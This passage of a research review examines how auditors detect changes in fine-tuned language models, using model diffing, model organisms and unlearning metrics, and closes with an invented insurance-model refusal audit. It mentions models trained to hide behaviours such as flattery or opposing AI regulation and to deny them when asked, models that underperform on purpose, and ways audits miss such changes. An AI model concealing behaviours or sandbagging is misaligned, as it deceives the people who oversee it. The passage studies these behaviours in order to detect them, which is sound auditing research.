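### Reports of changes that nobody planted

Contrastive decoding also recovered an unplanned feature of the training data. Its texts kept mentioning Dr. Elena Rodriguez, an invented expert who was a baking researcher in one organism and the chair of an FDA committee in another. The language model that wrote the training documents had reused her for unrelated subjects. Across four of the five subjects, she appeared in 44.1% of the training documents and 30.5% of the texts from contrastive decoding.

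The fifth subject, cakes, doesn't fit this explanation, because Rodriguez appeared in only 0.5% of the documents about cakes but in 49% of the texts from the cake organisms. Brzozowski and colleagues suggest that the released documents may not match the ones used in training, but they can't confirm it. Barez and colleagues describe attributing a feature to the fine-tuning itself as a general challenge for model diffing, and here even access to the apparent training data doesn't settle the question.

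An auditor also needs to know what results a method gives when there is nothing to find. Minder and colleagues' closest test of this compares three base models with their ordinary chat versions. ADL's tokens and steered texts were mostly no more relevant to chat training than the baselines were. In one model, the grader counted seven Chinese tokens as relevant, with meanings such as "on this basis" and "under the condition". These may be false positives, but Minder and colleagues couldn't check without the training data. Chat training is also broad and changes a model a great deal, so the comparison doesn't show how ADL behaves after harmless narrow training.

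The investigator's instructions create another problem, because they ask for the purpose of the fine-tuning and so assume that there was one. If the two models were identical, the score in contrastive decoding would be

$$(1+\beta)\log p - \beta\log p = \log p$$

which is ordinary sampling. The investigator would still receive 50 texts to explain, and might well find a theme in them. Diff Mining also returns a ranked list after any fine-tuning, however harmless.

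False alarms matter most when dangerous changes are rare. Suppose 5 of 100 models have a hidden property, and an investigator reports it in 90% of the models that have it and 20% of those that don't. The investigator would raise 4.5 correct alarms and 19 false ones on average, so fewer than one alarm in five would be correct. The published success rates correspond to the 90% detection rate, and these experiments provide no estimate of the false alarm rate.

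*Diff Mining* mentions an earlier auditing exercise that did include harmless models. Two models deliberately performed badly on certain tasks, and three did not. The auditors classified only one of the five correctly.

### Shared organisms, investigators and graders

Methods can agree because their tests have something in common. The contrastive-decoding study used the same fine-tuned weights as the ADL study, and *Diff Mining* used the same cake organism, investigator and grading framework. If something is odd about these organisms, every method may detect it.

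The cake organism shows how this can happen. ADL's tokens for it included "Precision" and "Professional", and Diff Mining's top ten included "Technique", "professionalism" and "Precision". Contrastive decoding produced a guide to "Professional Techniques for Perfect Moist Chocolate Cake". All three methods picked up the style of the synthetic documents, which has little to do with the false facts. In a table of correlations, this would look like convergence on the planted property unless the researcher also measured style as a separate trait.

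The choice of investigator also affects results. When Brzozowski and colleagues replaced their Qwen investigator with an open-weight model from OpenAI, the number of organisms on which contrastive decoding averaged a grade of at least 4 rose from 16 to all 20. They regard the original figure as conservative. With the new investigator, individual grades for the cake organism based on Qwen3-32B ranged from 1 to 5. In the ADL study, a weaker version of GPT-5 reached a grade of at least 4 on 60% of organisms, twice the share for the stronger version, although the weaker version was run only once and the stronger version's grades were averages of five runs.

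Grades from different papers are not comparable. In one example from the ADL study, the investigator got a 3 for the cake organism based on Gemma 3 1B. Brzozowski and colleagues used a different investigator and rubric, and gave ADL three 2s for the same organism.

Minder and colleagues tested whether their conclusions depended on the graders. Three language models agreed well when grading the investigator's descriptions, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.81 (1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement). They agreed less on which tokens were relevant (0.65), and GPT-5 mini, the grader in the main results, marked the most tokens as relevant. ADL still outperformed the baselines with every grader. This is good evidence of reliability, but all the graders used the same rubric, so any flaw in it would affect all their grades.

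In the study by Kempf and colleagues, Gemini 2.5 Flash helped to write the hypotheses for both methods and then judged them. This could make both methods look more accurate than they are, though it gives neither an obvious advantage. The judge was also inconsistent. It labelled one answer as assuming a female user because it contained the phrase "especially for women", but did not label another answer with the same phrase that way. Kempf and colleagues acknowledge that such judges can be unreliable. They used three other models to rate how interesting and how abstract the hypotheses were, and checked some findings by counting tables, equations and words. Counting is the better safeguard because it shares no method with the judge. Among safety benchmarks, too, a shared scoring format predicted agreement better than a shared concept did.

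### Unusually readable organisms

Minder and colleagues regard their own success as a warning about model organisms. Every document in a narrow training set has something in common, so a model can reduce its training loss by always leaning towards that subject, even on unrelated text. They tested this explanation by removing the lean. At each position, they replaced the part of the fine-tuned activation that lies along $\bar\delta$ with the corresponding part of the base activation:

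$$\tilde h^{\text{ft}} = P h^{\text{base}} + (I-P)h^{\text{ft}}, \qquad P = \frac{\bar\delta\bar\delta^\top}{\lVert\bar\delta\rVert^2}$$

Replacing activations along this direction made predictions on the fine-tuning documents worse in all three models tested. In two of them, it improved predictions on ordinary web text, as expected if the lean were a form of overfitting. In the third, Gemma 3 1B, replacing activations along other directions worsened predictions on web text about as much, so the result is unclear.

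The planted signal was also strong enough to stand out from ordinary chat training. Minder and colleagues compared the fine-tuned chat models with the original base models, so the difference included both the chat training and the false facts. The investigator's grades were not significantly lower.

Mixing unrelated web text into the training data weakened the traces considerably. One web text for every ten synthetic documents was enough to make a clear difference, and with equal amounts, the investigator's average grade no longer exceeded 2 in any setting. In Llama 3.2 1B, the false beliefs also became weaker, so part of the loss may reflect a smaller planted change. In Qwen3 1.7B and Gemma 3 1B, the beliefs weakened much less than the traces did. ADL therefore seems to measure how strongly a model leans towards a subject rather than how firmly it holds the false beliefs. The two occur together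 in narrow organisms, so a test that uses only such organisms can't separate them.

The bad-advice organisms gave a similar result. Adding unrelated conversations to the training data weakened the traces but left most of the misalignment. The investigator with ADL still did better than one that could only chat with the model.

Kocher and colleagues reply with evidence that Diff Mining works better when the training data is diluted. On the cake organism, it outperformed the logit-lens version of ADL at every mixture, including one with two web texts for every synthetic document. But the web text added noise. In many cases it made pornographic tokens more prominent, perhaps because earlier instruction training had suppressed them and the web text brought them back. An investigator could mistake these tokens for evidence of the fine-tuning's purpose.

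Brzozowski and colleagues address the concern about realism by testing models trained on existing datasets for causal and temporal reasoning. Contrastive decoding got the top grade for all four models that were each trained on one dataset without written reasoning steps, while ADL got 1s and 2s. However, contrastive decoding correctly identified whether the training data included reasoning steps in only two of five cases. The datasets also use fixed question templates, which the method recovered word for word. The results therefore show that the method works beyond invented documents, but not that it works on training data as varied as that of a commercial chat model.

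Minder and colleagues still expect model organisms to be useful. They recommend mixing in as much unrelated data as possible without losing the planted property.

In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) vary how they plant each behaviour. Each of their 56 models has one of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users or opposing AI regulation, and doesn't admit to it when asked. Models trained on synthetic documents were easier to audit than models trained on demonstrations of the behaviour, and stronger training against confession also made auditing harder. All 20 model organisms in the main test of contrastive decoding, and 20 of the 33 in the ADL study, learned from synthetic documents. The success rates in those two studies may therefore be too high for models that acquired the same behaviour in another way.

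## Unlearning, where outputs and internal knowledge come apart

Unlearning is fine-tuning that aims to remove something a model has learned, such as private details or dangerous knowledge. It is the reverse of the model organism experiments, in which researchers add a property and test whether a method finds it. An auditor needs to know whether the knowledge is gone or the model has only stopped showing it. Fine-tuning can suppress knowledge without removing it, so output measures and internal measures can disagree even when both are accurate.

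Researchers call the data they want to remove the forget set, and the rest the retain set. The simplest method, gradient ascent, runs ordinary training backwards on the forget set, which makes the correct next words less likely. Other methods train the model to reply "I don't know", or push its activations on the forget set towards a random vector. Most methods also train on the retain set to limit the damage.

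Researchers usually judge unlearning by how closely the result matches a model retrained only on the retain set, which excludes the forget set. An unlearned model can meet this standard and still answer some questions about the forget set correctly. *Benchmarking Unlearning for Vision Transformers* (Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou, 2026) reports that a network retrained without 3,000 of the CIFAR-100 training images still classified 69% of them correctly, because it had learned the same categories from other images.

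### Forgetting that brief retraining can reverse

Retraining a large language model is usually too expensive, so Xu, Yue and colleagues (2026), in *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, compared unlearned models with the originals rather than with retrained models. They then tested for relearning by briefly fine-tuning each unlearned model on a limited amount of data and checking whether its accuracy on the forget set came back. They call forgetting reversible if accuracy returns almost to its original level, and catastrophic if the model also loses its accuracy on the retain set.

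The language model Yi-6B originally had 78.9% accuracy on the forget set. After a single unlearning request, its accuracy mostly came back. After 100 requests in a row, the results depended on how aggressive the unlearning was, with the more aggressive setting using six times the learning rate.

| Unlearning method | Learning rate | Forget-set accuracy after unlearning | After relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
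| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | lower | 3.6% | 81.2% |
| Gradient ascent, plus training on the retain set | higher | 9.7% | 2.2% |
| Training on random labels | lower | 0.1% | 80.8% |
| Training on random labels | higher | 0.0% | 4.3% |

All four models appeared to have forgotten almost everything when judged only by their accuracy after unlearning. The model with the highest remaining accuracy recovered the least.

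Xu and colleagues looked for internal signs that would distinguish these cases before relearning. They used CKA, a distance based on principal components (the directions in which activations vary most), and Fisher information. The Fisher information of a weight $w_i$ is

$$F_i = \mathbb{E}_x\left[\left(\frac{\partial \log p(x)}{\partial w_i}\right)^2\right]$$

and it is high if small changes to that weight strongly affect the probability of the text. The distance measures how far the average activation has moved along the original model's two main directions, averaged over layers.

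With plain gradient ascent at the lower rate, the distance on the forget set was 11.5, and accuracy recovered from 9.1% to 80.0%. At the higher rate, the distance was 133, and accuracy reached only 2.1%. CKA with the original model stayed high in the reversible cases and low in the irreversible ones. In the irreversible cases, the Fisher information also shifted permanently towards lower values.

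So the internal measures distinguished suppressed ability from lost ability. But for all six methods, recovery was worse at the higher learning rate, so a researcher could have predicted much of the pattern from the training settings, as in Xia's study of CLIP. The measures also didn't show that the model had lost the forget set in particular. The models trained at the higher rate were broken, with a distance on the retain set of 121, almost as large as on the forget set.

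Ideal unlearning would permanently remove the forget set and keep everything else. Xu and colleagues found one case that seemed to come close, using a method that updates only the most influential weights. Forget-set accuracy fell to 37.8% and recovered only to 46.9% after relearning, while retain-set accuracy fell from 65.5% to 55.9%. However, this test used relearning data from the retain set, whereas in the main experiments even a small part of the forget set was enough to restore performance. The distance on the forget set was 11.8, nearly the same as in the gradient-ascent run that recovered completely, so no single threshold on this distance separates reversible from irreversible forgetting.

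Another problem is that relearning on the forget set can teach the material again. One model reached 83.8% after relearning, above its original accuracy. Xu and colleagues suggest that unlearning had reorganised its representations in a helpful way, but the extra training may have taught it more. To separate recovery from new learning, researchers need to give the same training to a model that never saw the forget set.

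### Comparison with models that never saw the data

Yong, Ong and Chan (2026), in *Erased, but Not Gone*, made this comparison with image classifiers, which are cheap enough to retrain many times. They begin with a theorem: a model can match the retrained model's outputs exactly and still have different representations. The proof is a construction. Suppose the output layer multiplies the final vector $h$ by a matrix $W$, and some nonzero vector $z_0$ satisfies $Wz_0 = 0$. Take the retrained model and add $z_0$ to its final vector for every input in the forget set. The outputs are the same as before, since

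$$W(h + z_0) = Wh + Wz_0 = Wh$$

but the vectors for the forget set have moved, and a linear probe could detect the shift.

Such a vector always exists if the final vector has more dimensions than there are classes. ResNet-18, the network in the main experiments, has a final vector of 512 dimensions and scores ten classes, so at least 502 dimensions have no effect on the outputs. Most language models have more tokens than dimensions, and the theorem by Nielsen and colleagues rules out this construction at the last layer of these models. Earlier layers can still contain information that later layers ignore.

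CKA computed on the forget set alone would miss the change in this proof, because every vector there moves by the same amount and centring removes a constant shift. The theorem shows that output tests are insufficient, but not that CKA is the right measure to add.

Yong and colleagues removed the airplane class from networks trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset with ten image classes. They also trained ten networks without airplanes, using different seeds, to measure how much retrained networks differ. The table combines their main measurements for four of the seven unlearning methods. For the probe, they froze each network and trained a new output layer on all ten classes. The last column gives the number of passes through the relearning data before a network correctly classified 90% of the airplanes in the test set.

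| Network | Accuracy on airplanes | CKA with retrained networks, airplanes | Probe accuracy on airplanes | Passes needed to relearn |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 98.7% | 0.580 | 98.2% | – |
| Retrained | 0% | 0.800 | 45.1% | 44–48 (7 of 10 networks) |
| SCRUB | 0% | 0.517 | 46.0% | 4–5 (3 of 3 runs) |
| Amnesiac | 0% | 0.087 | 74.7% | not reached (3 runs) |
| SSD | 0% | 0.603 | 70.2% | 25–35 (3 of 3 runs) |
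| POUR-D | 0.02% | 0.630 | 70.2% | 15–16 (2 of 3 runs) |

Pairs of retrained networks had CKA scores between about 0.78 and 0.84 on airplanes. Another retrained network fell within that range, but the networks produced by all seven unlearning methods fell outside it. This is good evidence that the differences exceed variation between seeds. It is weaker evidence that knowledge of airplanes remains, since a low CKA score shows only that two networks represent the images differently. By this measure, SCRUB and Amnesiac produced networks further from the retrained networks than the original network was.

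The probe gives a more specific result, but its result also has to be compared with that of the retrained networks. The probe identified 45% of airplanes in those networks, even though they had never seen an airplane in this training, because features learned from other classes help in recognising airplanes. The result for SCRUB's network is at the same level, so it has forgotten airplanes by the probe's measure, but by CKA it is still very different from a retrained network. These results are compatible because the probe tests for one piece of information, while CKA compares the whole arrangement of the representations.

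For SSD and POUR-D, the relearning results support the probe's. Both reached 90% sooner than the retrained networks and kept 77% to 83% accuracy on the other nine classes, compared with 36% to 58% for the retrained networks. The original training evidently left something that made airplanes easier to relearn. The size of this advantage is uncertain because there were only three runs per method.

The relearning test is inconclusive for the other two cases. SCRUB's network relearned fastest, but its accuracy on every other class dropped to zero, as it would if the network labelled every image an airplane. Amnesiac's network never relearned, even though a probe could recover the class from its activations well above the retrained level. Information that a probe can recover may be hard to use in further training, or the test may have been too short.

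It is also doubtful that these networks succeeded even when judged by their outputs. Yong and colleagues define output forgetting as matching the retrained model's outputs, but in practice they count low accuracy and low membership inference scores as success. Membership inference tries to tell whether an example was in the training data. The retrained network scored 26.3%, while Amnesiac and SSD scored 4.2% and 4.9%, which is too low if the aim is to match the retrained network. Part of the apparent gap between outputs and representations therefore comes from using coarse output tests, which miss differences that a more careful comparison of outputs would show.

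### Measuring depth by activation patching

*Measuring the Depth of LLM Unlearning via Activation Patching* (Lee, Kim and Jo, 2026) measures how much knowledge remains in a language model with an intervention. It uses TOFU, a set of questions about fictional authors. These authors don't appear in a model's earlier training data, so researchers can produce a retrained model with little compute by fine-tuning the same base model on only some of them.

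The method uses three models: the full model, which learned about all the authors, the retrained model and the unlearned model. It first copies the retrained model's activations at one layer into the full model, at the positions that predict the answer, and records how much the log-probability of the correct answer falls. Call this fall $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$. It then does the same with the unlearned model's activations to get $\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}$. If the unlearned model has lost as much as the retrained model never learned, the two falls should be equal. The Unlearning Depth Score (UDS) for one question is

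$$\mathrm{UDS} = \frac{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}\cdot \operatorname{clip}\big(\Delta_\ell^{\text{unl}}/\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}},\,0,\,1\big)}{\sum_\ell \Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}}$$

where the sums include only layers with a $\Delta_\ell^{\text{ret}}$ above 0.05, and "clip" limits the ratio to the range from 0 to 1. A score of 0 means that the knowledge is intact and 1 means that it has fallen to the retrained level.

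As expected, the score was higher for models that had been trained on less of the forget set. Versions of a 1-billion-parameter Llama model that were never trained on 10% and 50% of the set scored 0.153 and 0.496, respectively. The 8-billion-parameter versions scored 0.101 and 0.455.

### Scoring 20 metrics

Lee and colleagues then compared UDS with 19 other metrics, using two criteria from *OpenUnlearning* (2025), a framework for testing both unlearning methods and the metrics used to evaluate them. The first criterion, faithfulness, is how well a metric separates 30 models trained with the forget set from 30 trained without it. The score is the probability that the metric ranks a random model from the first group above a random model from the second, so 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

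The second is robustness, which they measured on models from a pool of 150 that they had unlearned with eight methods. A good metric should barely change when someone compresses the model by storing its weights less precisely. It should also respond to brief relearning in the same way for the unlearned model as for the retrained one. If relearning shifts the score by $u$ in the unlearned model and by $v$ in the retrained one, stability under relearning is

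$$R = 1 - \frac{|u - v|}{|u| + |v|}$$

For example, if relearning raises a score by 0.05 in the retrained model and 0.45 in the unlearned one, $R$ is $1 - 0.40/0.50 = 0.2$. The table shows seven of the 20 metrics.

| Metric | Faithfulness | Stability under compression | Stability under relearning |
|---|---|---|---|
| UDS | 0.971 | 0.968 | 0.900 |
| Truth Ratio | 0.947 | 0.996 | 0.234 |
| Logit lens | 0.927 | 0.959 | 0.812 |
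| Extraction strength (how much of the answer the model can complete) | 0.891 | 0.970 | 0.770 |
| ROUGE (word overlap with the right answer) | 0.722 | 0.934 | 0.203 |
| Fisher information | 0.712 | 0.583 | 0.946 |
| CKA | 0.648 | 0.997 | 0.013 |

Truth Ratio uses only output probabilities. It is $p_c/(p_c+p_w)$, where $p_c$ is the model's average probability per token for the correct answer and $p_w$ is the same for altered, incorrect answers. A model with no training data about an author should assign similar probabilities to both, while one that has learned the facts should assign a higher probability to the correct answer.

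CKA does much worse, and the way Lee and colleagues turn it into a score may contribute. At each layer, they measure how far a model has moved from the full model's similarity to the retrained model towards a perfect match:

$$\frac{\mathrm{CKA}(\text{unlearned},\text{retrained}) - \mathrm{CKA}(\text{full},\text{retrained})}{1-\mathrm{CKA}(\text{full},\text{retrained})}$$

If the full and retrained models already have a CKA of 0.98, a model at 0.99 scores 0.5 and a model at 0.97 scores 0 after clipping. When the models are this similar, small differences unrelated to the forget set can greatly change the score. The low $R$ for CKA shows that the shifts in the unlearned and retrained models had very different sizes or opposite signs, but both shifts may have been small.

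Lee and colleagues designed UDS, the metric that came first overall, so their ranking needs confirmation from another team. With 30 models in each group, a faithfulness of 0.947 has a standard error of about 0.03, so the order of the top three could be partly chance, but the gap between them and CKA is too large to be chance. UDS also isn't best on every test, since Fisher information was more stable under relearning and Truth Ratio was more stable under compression. All the results in this comparison come from one dataset and a 1-billion-parameter model.

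*Open-MMUnlearning* (2026), a newer comparison, tested 13 metrics on a different kind of model and got a different ranking. The model, LLaVA-1.5-7B, reads both images and text. BLEU, which measures overlap with a reference text, came first overall, and a version of ROUGE came second. The Kolmogorov–Smirnov test, a statistical comparison of answer probabilities, was the most faithful metric but was less robust than Truth Ratio. A metric's rank in one setting therefore doesn't reliably predict its rank in another.

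### Why a faithful output metric can miss hidden knowledge

Truth Ratio almost perfectly separates the 30 models trained on the forget set from the 30 trained without it, but it is unstable when unlearned models relearn. This is probably because none of the 60 models used to test faithfulness had been through unlearning. Among those models, only the ones trained on the forget set hold the facts, and they also show them in their outputs, so any good measure of outputs also predicts internal knowledge. Unlearning breaks that link because many unlearning methods train the outputs directly.

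In the faithfulness test, the models that hold the knowledge are exactly the ones that show it in their outputs, so the test provides convergent evidence but no discriminant evidence. A harder test would include models that certainly hold the knowledge but no longer show it. A researcher could make some by training only the final layer to suppress the answers, which would leave the earlier layers identical to those of the full model.

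The robustness test partly fills this gap. Lee and colleagues calculate a metric's robustness score using only models that the metric classifies as unlearned and that have kept at least 80% of their general ability. Truth Ratio's robustness score of 0.234 therefore describes models that Truth Ratio had classified as unlearned. When these models relearned, their Truth Ratio scores often changed by very different amounts from the retrained model's, probably because some still held the knowledge.

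An output metric should change if relearning makes a model give the right answers again, so low stability isn't necessarily a fault. High stability isn't enough to make a metric good, because a metric that always gave the same score would be perfectly stable. In *Open-MMUnlearning*, two tests (fill-in-the-blank and classification) were highly robust but poor at separating models with the knowledge from models without it.

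### When two internal measures disagree

Activation patching can also test another internal measure, the logit lens. Lee and colleagues compared the logit lens with UDS, which uses activation patching, on a model that had learned to prefer replies such as "I don't know". For one question about an invented author, where the correct answer was "historical fiction", the logit lens gave an erasure score of 0.801, while UDS gave 0.209.

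| Layer | Erasure by logit lens | Erasure by patching |
|---|---|---|
| 7 | 1.000 | 0.000 |
| 9 | 1.000 | 0.113 |
| 11 | 1.000 | 0.105 |
| 13 | 1.000 | 0.230 |
| 15 | 0.254 | 0.254 |

The logit lens here uses the full model's output head. If unlearning has rotated or distorted an activation, the head can't decode the information it still contains. Patching first runs the activation through the full model's remaining layers, which recovered most of the answer. The two methods agree at layer 15, the last layer, because only the output head remains after it.

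This is strong evidence that the logit lens was wrong about the middle layers, at least for this example. But it only shows what the full model can do with the unlearned model's activations, and the unlearned model may not be able to do the same by itself. The unlearned model was also made from the full model, so its activations may fit the full model's later layers better than the retrained model's do, which could make the knowledge look more intact than it is.

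Output measures and internal depth disagreed in both directions across unlearning methods. Lee and colleagues scored each method's best model from 0 to 1 on how closely it resembled the retrained model on membership inference. NPO, which treats the forgotten answers as replies to avoid, scored 0.875 on membership inference but only 0.619 on UDS. UNDIAL, which trains the model to imitate its own outputs with the correct answers made less likely, scored 0.091 on membership inference and 0.871 on UDS. Such large reversals would be surprising if the two were noisy measures of the same trait. However, UNDIAL's high UDS score may partly reflect damage, because UDS clips the ratio at 1 and so counts damage beyond the retrained level as perfect forgetting.

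An average can also hide differences between question types within one model. A model trained to answer "I don't know" had an overall depth score of 0.076, but it scored 0.624 on the 21 yes/no questions and less than 0.05 on every other type. Lee and colleagues suggest that "I don't know" acts as a denial of a yes/no answer and so changes deeper layers, whereas it replaces only the output when the answer is a person's name or a book title.

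### When behaviour changes and CKA does not

In Xu and colleagues' work, a high CKA with the original model was a sign that the old behaviour could return. Balaji, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *One Modality to Forget Them All*, report a case where a high CKA could lead an auditor to underestimate a change in behaviour. They used harmful text to train three vision-language models to stop giving harmful answers, and tested whether the effect extended to images. In LLaVA, the rate of harmful answers to images fell from 86% to 1%, while CKA for harmful images stayed at 0.95.

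Balaji and colleagues tested transfer from text to images and from images to text in each of the three models. In five of the six cases, a lower CKA went with a greater reduction in harmful answers. The exception was in LLaVA, where they think unlearning moved the decision boundary near the output without reorganising the representations behind it. They also conclude that this kind of unlearning changes what a model tends to say without erasing the underlying knowledge. If that reading is correct, CKA was a poor guide to LLaVA's behaviour in this case but accurately reflected its internal representations.

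The 1% may be too low because it comes from automatic grading. When people checked a small sample of answers from unlearned models, they found that one of the study's two automatic graders had missed about three-quarters of the unsafe ones.

The vision transformers that unlearned CIFAR-100 images show another way for CKA to diverge from outputs. Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou scored each network by how closely its accuracy matched the retrained network's on three sets of images:

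$$\mathrm{ToW} = (1-\Delta a_{\text{forget}})(1-\Delta a_{\text{retain}})(1-\Delta a_{\text{test}})$$

where each $\Delta a$ is the absolute difference in accuracy. The best method raised this score from 0.670 to 0.975 in one architecture and from 0.619 to 0.931 in another. Yet the unlearned networks were not necessarily closer to the retrained network by CKA than the original networks had been. Most of the differences were in the later layers.

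Zhao, Luca and Triantafillou conclude that successful unlearning doesn't require a network to reproduce the retrained network's internal representations. That is reasonable if the goal is to match accuracy, but CKA doesn't measure whether the networks still hold information about the removed images. The layer-by-layer comparison also doesn't include pairs of retrained networks, so some of the distance may be ordinary variation between training runs.

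### What the interventions settled

In Yi-6B, accuracy fell to near zero while activations stayed largely intact. Relearning resolved this disagreement because accuracy came back. Patching resolved the disagreement between the logit lens and UDS on the "historical fiction" question. For SSD and POUR-D, relearning supported the probe over the output tests, with the retrained networks as a control. The disagreement between CKA and the probe on SCRUB is unresolved, and it is still unclear what the vision transformers retain.

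Patching and relearning are both meant to measure knowledge that remains after a model's outputs have changed, so researchers should also check them against each other. Lee and colleagues argue that UDS is stable enough to replace many relearning tests. Correlating UDS with relearning speed across their 150 models, separately for each unlearning method and learning rate, would test this directly. A strong correlation would be good convergent evidence because the two methods share little besides the forget set and the retrained model.

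## Telling error from a second kind of change, and what an audit should record

Relearning and patching resolved some disagreements about unlearned models because researchers knew which knowledge to look for. An auditor with an ordinary fine-tuned model may know only that two measures conflict. Seven checks, ordered roughly from least to most effort, can help find out why. They come from separate studies, and no published study appears to have tested them as a sequence.

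An invented case shows how they work. An insurance company fine-tunes a chat model to answer customers' questions, and an auditor wants to know whether the training affected refusals. All the numbers are fictional:

- The base model refuses 470 of 500 harmful requests and the insurance model refuses 468. Both always write the most likely next token.
- On a typical harmful request, the KL divergence from the base model to the insurance model is 0.007 nats at the first token of the reply.
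- A probe fitted to the base model at layer 20 predicts which of 1,000 requests, half of them harmful, the model will refuse. Its accuracy is 95% on the base model and 81% on the insurance model.
- On harmful requests, the distance between the two models' activations at layer 20 averages 0.22 times the length of the base model's activations.

Refusal hasn't changed in the model's outputs, but both internal measures have shifted. The company didn't train on harmful requests, so any change in refusal would be a side effect. *Introspecting Alignment Shifts Beyond Behaviors Implanted Through Fine-Tuning* (2026) treats such side effects as an important practical case.

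### Repeated measurements and control runs

The auditor starts by repeating each measurement, because noise alone can make an unreliable measure differ from the others. Refitting the probe and using new requests checks whether the result depends on how it was measured, while fine-tuning again with a new seed checks whether it depends on the training run. If the drop in probe accuracy disappears with new requests, the first result depended on the original requests. If it persists with new requests but doesn't appear in newly trained models, the first fine-tuned model did change, but partly by chance. An auditor who has to approve that model should still take the change seriously.

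Noise doesn't explain the disagreement in the invented case. The probe's accuracy stays between 79% and 83% across new requests and three new training runs, and the activation difference stays between 0.20 and 0.24. The refusal result is also fairly precise. The models differ on 14 of the 500 requests, so the 95% interval for the change in refusal rate is −1.9 to +1.1 percentage points.

A control run trains the same base model, with the same settings, on data that shouldn't affect the trait. Ciaperoni, Pappalardo and colleagues (2026) call the result a placebo model in their position paper, *Comparing Explanations is Not Enough, Explain the Change*. They argue that auditors need to explain the change in behaviour. Finding a difference between two models' internals isn't enough, because that difference may be unrelated to the behaviour or may appear after any fine-tuning. Their ten requirements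 for an explanation include robustness to new seeds and prompts, specificity to the training, and a causal test.

In the paper's worked example, Ciaperoni and colleagues fine-tuned four models on bad medical advice. The smallest was a version of Qwen2.5 with half a billion parameters. On 93 prompts describing medical emergencies, the share of answers recommending urgent care fell from 29.0% to 10.8%. A placebo model trained on correct medical advice recommended urgent care on 36.6%. Subtracting the placebo's change from the change after bad advice gives

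$$(10.8 - 29.0) - (36.6 - 29.0) = 10.8 - 36.6 = -25.8 \text{ points}$$

The base model's rate cancels out, so this figure compares the effect of bad advice with that of good advice. Using a placebo trained on an unrelated subject would instead measure the effect of bad advice relative to fine-tuning in general.

They did use an unrelated placebo, trained on creative writing, in a test on Llama 3.1 8B that looked only at the models' answers. Adding the clause "but it's probably something serious" to the emergency prompts made the base model recommend urgent care more often. The clause made almost no difference to the model trained on bad advice and had no significant effect on the placebo either, so insensitivity to such warnings may not be specific to training on bad advice. The 95% interval for the difference between the two fine-tuned models was −12.9 to 7.5 points, so the bad advice may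 still have had a moderate effect of its own.

The hypothetical auditor also trains a placebo model on general conversation. The placebo's activation difference is 0.15, and the base model's probe is 94% accurate on it. Much of the activation difference could therefore come from fine-tuning on any data, but the drop in probe accuracy seems specific to the insurance training. If both changes had been just as large in the placebo, the auditor would have had no reason to attribute either to the insurance data.

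### Invariances and the size of the update

The auditor next checks whether the measures disagree because of what each one ignores. A linear map of the activations could explain the drop in the probe's accuracy, so the auditor refits the probe to the insurance model, and accuracy recovers to 94%. The model still encodes the information, but along a different direction. If the refitted probe had also failed, the information might have been lost.

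KL divergence is insensitive to changes in unlikely tokens, so the auditor also looks at the probability that a reply begins by complying. On a typical harmful request, this rises from 0.1% to 1.0%. Counting only two kinds of opening, refusing and complying, the KL divergence is

$$0.999\ln\frac{0.999}{0.990} + 0.001\ln\frac{0.001}{0.010} \approx 0.0090 - 0.0023 = 0.0067 \text{ nats}$$

A tenfold increase in the chance of a harmful opening therefore accounts for nearly all of the divergence of 0.007. The log-odds of refusing, the logarithm of the probability of refusing divided by the probability of complying, fall from 6.9 to 4.6. The output measure had detected the change, but its scale made the change look negligible.

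Ciaperoni and colleagues had a similar problem with CKA. In their three larger models, ordinary CKA was lowest at the last layer because a few dimensions with very large values dominated the score. They then used whitened CKA, which first puts every dimension on the same scale. For Llama 3.1 8B, this moved the lowest score to layer 13 of 32, but both results can be correct.

They chose layers less systematically for the other two models. In Qwen3-4B, the lowest whitened score was at layer 15, but copying activations there produced several garbled answers, so they used layer 13. In Qwen2.5-14B, the lowest score was at the last layer, but they used the third-to-last. An auditor should fix the rule for choosing a layer in advance, or report results for every layer.

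Training length and update size also need attention. Partial correlations require many runs, so an auditor with only one model to examine can instead train a placebo until its weights have changed by the same amount. The invented placebo had a relative weight change of 0.006, compared with 0.010 for the insurance model, so the auditor trains it for longer:

| Invented measurement | Insurance model | Placebo | Placebo, trained longer |
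|---|---|---|---|
| Relative weight change | 0.010 | 0.006 | 0.010 |
| Activation difference | 0.22 | 0.15 | 0.21 |
| Accuracy of the base model's probe | 81% | 94% | 93% |
| Accuracy of a refitted probe | 94% | 95% | 94% |
| Chance of a complying opening | 1.0% | 0.1% | 0.1% |

The longer placebo run accounts for the whole activation difference, but not for the probe's drop or the higher chance of a complying opening. The two internal changes, the activation difference and the probe's drop, therefore have different causes, although they had seemed to support each other.

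If the insurance data had some of its effect by causing larger updates, matching the update size would hide that part, so it's better to report both placebo runs. Ciaperoni and colleagues gave their placebo the same LoRA settings as the model trained on bad advice, but the same settings can produce updates of different sizes.

### Changing one part of a method at a time

A method includes its prompts, layer, preprocessing, sampling rule and grader. If an auditor changes several of these at once and the results then agree, the auditor can't tell which one caused the disagreement.

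The medical example contains such a case. Ciaperoni and colleagues copied the base model's activations at one layer into the model trained on bad advice. Its safety, rated by a language model on a scale from 1 to 5, rose from 1.97 to 3.73, above the base model's 3.57. But recommendations of urgent care, counted by keyword, rose only from 10.8% to 22.6%, about two-thirds of the way back to the base model's 29.0%.

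The measures use different graders and grade different things, since an answer can be fairly safe without recommending urgent care. They probably also use different prompts, because the keyword count covers only the 93 emergencies and the study's default was a wider set of 150. If the language model rated only the 93 emergency answers, the result would show how much the prompts matter. The model could then judge whether each of those answers recommends urgent care, which would test the keyword count.

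In the invented case, the auditor keeps the requests and the grader but changes how the models choose their words. The first test always used the most likely token, and now the auditor samples 100 replies to each request. If the attempts are independent and every complying opening leads to a harmful answer, the chance of at least one harmful answer should rise from

$$1 - 0.999^{100} \approx 10\% \quad\text{to}\quad 1 - 0.99^{100} \approx 63\%$$

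The auditor finds an increase from 8% to 55% of the 462 requests that both models had refused. So refusal behaviour changed, and the original test couldn't detect the change because it allowed each model only one answer per request. If repeated sampling had made no difference, the auditor could have tried longer conversations or other languages, again changing one thing at a time.

### Interventions and predictions

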